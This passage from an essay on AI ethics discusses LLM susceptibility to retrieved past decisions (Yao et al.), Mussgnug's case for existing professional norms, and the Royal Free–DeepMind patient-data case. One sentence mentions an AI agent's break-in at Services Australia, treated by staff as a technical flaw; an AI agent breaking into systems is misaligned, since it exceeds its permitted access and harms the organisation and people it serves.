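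In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey ways to use law in designing AI, including case repositories. They think AI systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgements that reasoning from precedent requires. They also describe compliance with the law as a minimum standard for good conduct, to be combined with other methods.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) now provides better evidence of the risk of copying bad decisions. The researchers gave seven models 65 requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like, each with the relevant written policy and three nearly identical past cases. In one request, a guest wanted an Airbnb refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. The researchers changed only the decisions recorded for the past cases.

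When the facts of the past cases favoured approval, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests if the recorded decisions were approvals and 6.4% if they were denials. When the facts favoured denial, it approved 76.7% after recorded approvals and 32.1% after recorded denials. On average, the approval rate was 39.1 percentage points higher with recorded approvals than with recorded denials. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should follow the written criteria reduced this effect to 21.8 points. When a keyword search picked the cases from a larger store, reversing the stored decisions still moved the model's decisions 24.9 points towards the reversed ones.

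The largest Claude and GPT models did not follow the recorded decisions in this way, but the facts of past cases still influenced them. With no decisions recorded, all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve a request when shown stronger past claims than when shown weaker ones. A complaint about ten minutes of hot water seems minor next to one from a guest who had no running water. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose close calls, so clear-cut requests may be less affected. Even so, a company could not make its records harmless just by deleting the old decisions.

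### Who chose the cases, and what happens when none fits

A repository also depends on who built it. The experts in Feng and colleagues' workshops were lawyers and two law students, all from the United States or Britain. They considered the children who might play the game, but a child psychologist might have named features that no lawyer would. Someone also has to decide whose ratings will count as precedents, since the two groups in the toxicity task can rate the same post differently.

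New situations are harder still, because a search for the 15 closest cases returns 15 cases even if none is close. A careful reader can reject them all but then has to decide on some other basis, and a less careful reader may settle for the nearest match. Staff at Services Australia did something similar in 2026 when they treated an AI agent's break-in as an ordinary technical flaw.

### Treating AI as uncharted territory

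The second alternative starts from norms that already govern a field. Mussgnug, whose use of contextual integrity came up in the discussion of Grok, argues that AI ethics often treats AI as a separate moral domain that needs new principles and virtues. He thinks this draws attention away from existing norms and makes them seem optional for AI developers until somebody has "translated" them. Donald Gotterbarn made a similar objection to computer ethics in 1991, pointing out that robbing someone with a scalpel does not raise a problem of medical ethics.

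Mussgnug gives examples from several fields:

- In psychiatry, clinicians rule out other conditions one by one before they settle on a diagnosis. A program that finds statistical signs of depression in someone's posts skips this process, and the person may arrive at a clinic already convinced of the result.
- In development research, experts are expected to check that a measure of poverty captures what they mean by poverty. Developers who estimate poverty from satellite images often omit this check, which could send aid to the wrong places.
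- In journalism, publishers who use AI to write articles without the usual editorial practices may further damage public trust.

He thinks developers should follow such norms by default and justify any departure. The same would apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which would have to respect the norms of each role it takes on, just as a person who works at a bank and volunteers at a school has to respect the norms of both. This is sensible because norms such as a psychiatrist's rule against hasty diagnosis reflect experience of past mistakes that software companies do not yet have.

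The causal part of the argument has less support. Mussgnug shows that AI projects ignore established norms and that some writing on AI ethics treats AI as a new domain, but not that this writing causes projects to ignore the norms. Developers might also ignore a norm because they have never heard of it, or because following it costs money.

### The Royal Free hospital's patient records

Whittlestone and colleagues used the Royal Free's work with DeepMind as an example of a tension between better care and privacy. It is also a good test of Mussgnug's argument. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust runs public hospitals, and DeepMind is Google's AI company. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, reconstructed the early history:

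- In July 2015, clinicians from the trust approached DeepMind about developing software. The result was Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury.
- On 29 September, the trust and Google signed an eight-page agreement. It allowed much broader uses than an app for kidney injury.
- On 18 November, identifiable patient records began to flow to servers working for DeepMind. They covered every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years.
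- In February 2016, DeepMind announced the project without mentioning how much data it had received. *New Scientist* revealed the extent in April.

DeepMind and the trust said Streams applied a standard NHS formula without machine learning, so the dispute was about how the trust shared patients' records with an AI company, not about a failure of AI. British hospitals already had a norm that staff may share a patient's information with others directly caring for that patient, because the patient can be taken to agree. Sharing it with anyone else normally requires explicit consent or official approval.

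The trust relied on this implied consent for all the records, but it also said that kidney injury affected more than one in six in-patients. Powles and Hodson inferred from this figure that as many as five in six patients might have no direct care relationship with DeepMind, though they thought the exact share was very unclear. The records included people who had never had a blood test and people who had died. The trust maintained that it shared the data only for clinical safety testing. *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data* (Taylor and Wilson, 2020) records this position in a correction to an earlier article.

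In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free NHS trust had broken the Data Protection Act by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not adequately informed patients, who would not reasonably have expected this use. The ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* adds that the trust assessed the effects on privacy only after DeepMind had the data. Digital Health quotes the regulator's conclusion that the trust had also breached its common law duty to keep patients' information confidential.

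The ICO did not impose a fine, as A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) notes. It asked the trust to establish a legal basis for the project, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit.

The finding was against the trust, which controlled the data, but DeepMind admitted mistakes too. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, DeepMind said it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". It had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians, not as something that patients and the public should help shape.

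This supports Mussgnug's claim that technology projects can bypass good norms, but it does not show that AI ethics gave anyone an excuse to do so. Most AI ethics documents appeared after the data transfer, and the trust already had experience with medical confidentiality. DeepMind's own explanation was that it moved too quickly and took too narrow a view of whom the project affected, which is closer to the framing error that Selbst and colleagues describe.

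### When the existing norm is itself in dispute

The rest of the case gives less support for relying on existing norms, because experts disagreed about what the norm was. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and, according to its *Digital health*, concluded that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful. It argued that sharing information does not breach confidence if doing so would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional.

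Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on patient data as National Data Guardian, rejected this test. In a letter to the ICO, she argued that what matters is what patients would reasonably expect (National Data Guardian, 2018). The auditors had relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, a case about anonymised information, decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. Later rulings had moved towards the patient's point of view. In one, a judge wrote that a court should imagine being a reasonable person in need of the treatment.

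A hospital that relied only on precedent could therefore have chosen the wrong one. The conscience test also resembles medicine's old assumption that the doctor knows best. Caldicott's objection drew on case law and professional guidance, but also on the general principle that there should be "no surprises" for patients about who has seen their information.

The norm of implied consent had developed for teams of doctors, nurses and therapists treating a patient, and it gave little guidance on scale. Caldicott acknowledged that there was little case law on the norm's limits. In *Common law duty of confidentiality*, Information Commissioner Denham (2018) wrote that she knew of no guidance on how hospitals could meet the duty of confidence when introducing technology like Streams. Caldicott relied on another general principle, proportionality, to question the use of 1.6 million records for an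 app that would help relatively few patients.

In 2017 the ICO was not persuaded that testing required so many records. Its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reported that the trust had since shown that clinical testing did require large volumes of data to keep patients safe. The ICO closed the case but still rejected the conscience test and called for greater clarity about confidentiality.

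Mussgnug accepts that some norms reflect racism, sexism or colonial history and that people should change them. His presumption only requires critics to explain what is wrong with a norm first. But they usually can't do that by appealing to the norm itself. A patient who objects to a rule that suits doctors has to appeal to something broader, such as autonomy or equality.

### How medicine and law combine the three

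Medicine and law use principles, rules and cases together. Respect for patients' privacy is a principle, the limit on sharing without explicit consent is a rule, and the dispute over Streams is a case about whether testing an app counts as care. A case can show that a rule is vague, and a change in general law can weaken an old precedent, as the Human Rights Act did to *Source Informatics*. An incident may therefore require a change at only one of these levels.

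| Level | What an incident should change | When the change is needed | The Royal Free case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Record the decision and the reasons for it, and mark older decisions that no longer hold | People might otherwise repeat the mistake or rely on a bad precedent | Testing an app on 1.6 million records is not direct care |
| Rules | State who must do what, and by when | Informed people could not tell what to do, or followed the rule and harm still occurred | Guidance on confidentiality when testing new technology |
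| Principles | Add a missing value, or change how much weight one has | No reasonable reading of the principles condemns the wrong | No change needed |

The principles needed no change because the Data Protection Act already required organisations to process personal information fairly, lawfully and without excess. *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017), by medConfidential, which had complained in June 2016, reports that the trust breached four of the Act's eight principles. The clearest of the six findings is that the trust did not follow principles that applied to it. It was also unclear how the duty of confidence applied to testing. Privacy and better care conflicted less than they seemed to, because the ICO thought the trust could make the required changes and continue the work. The law's principles also worked eventually, since a complaint led to an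 investigation and the trust changed its practices.

A repository for AI models would need a similar way to overturn its precedents. As Yao and colleagues note, engineers already have methods for removing stored cases whose outcomes differ from those of similar cases. These methods can catch an isolated mistake but not a consistent injustice. If a benefits office had wrongly refused migrants for ten years, its refusals would be consistent with each other, so someone would have to object on the principle that the office should treat applicants equally.
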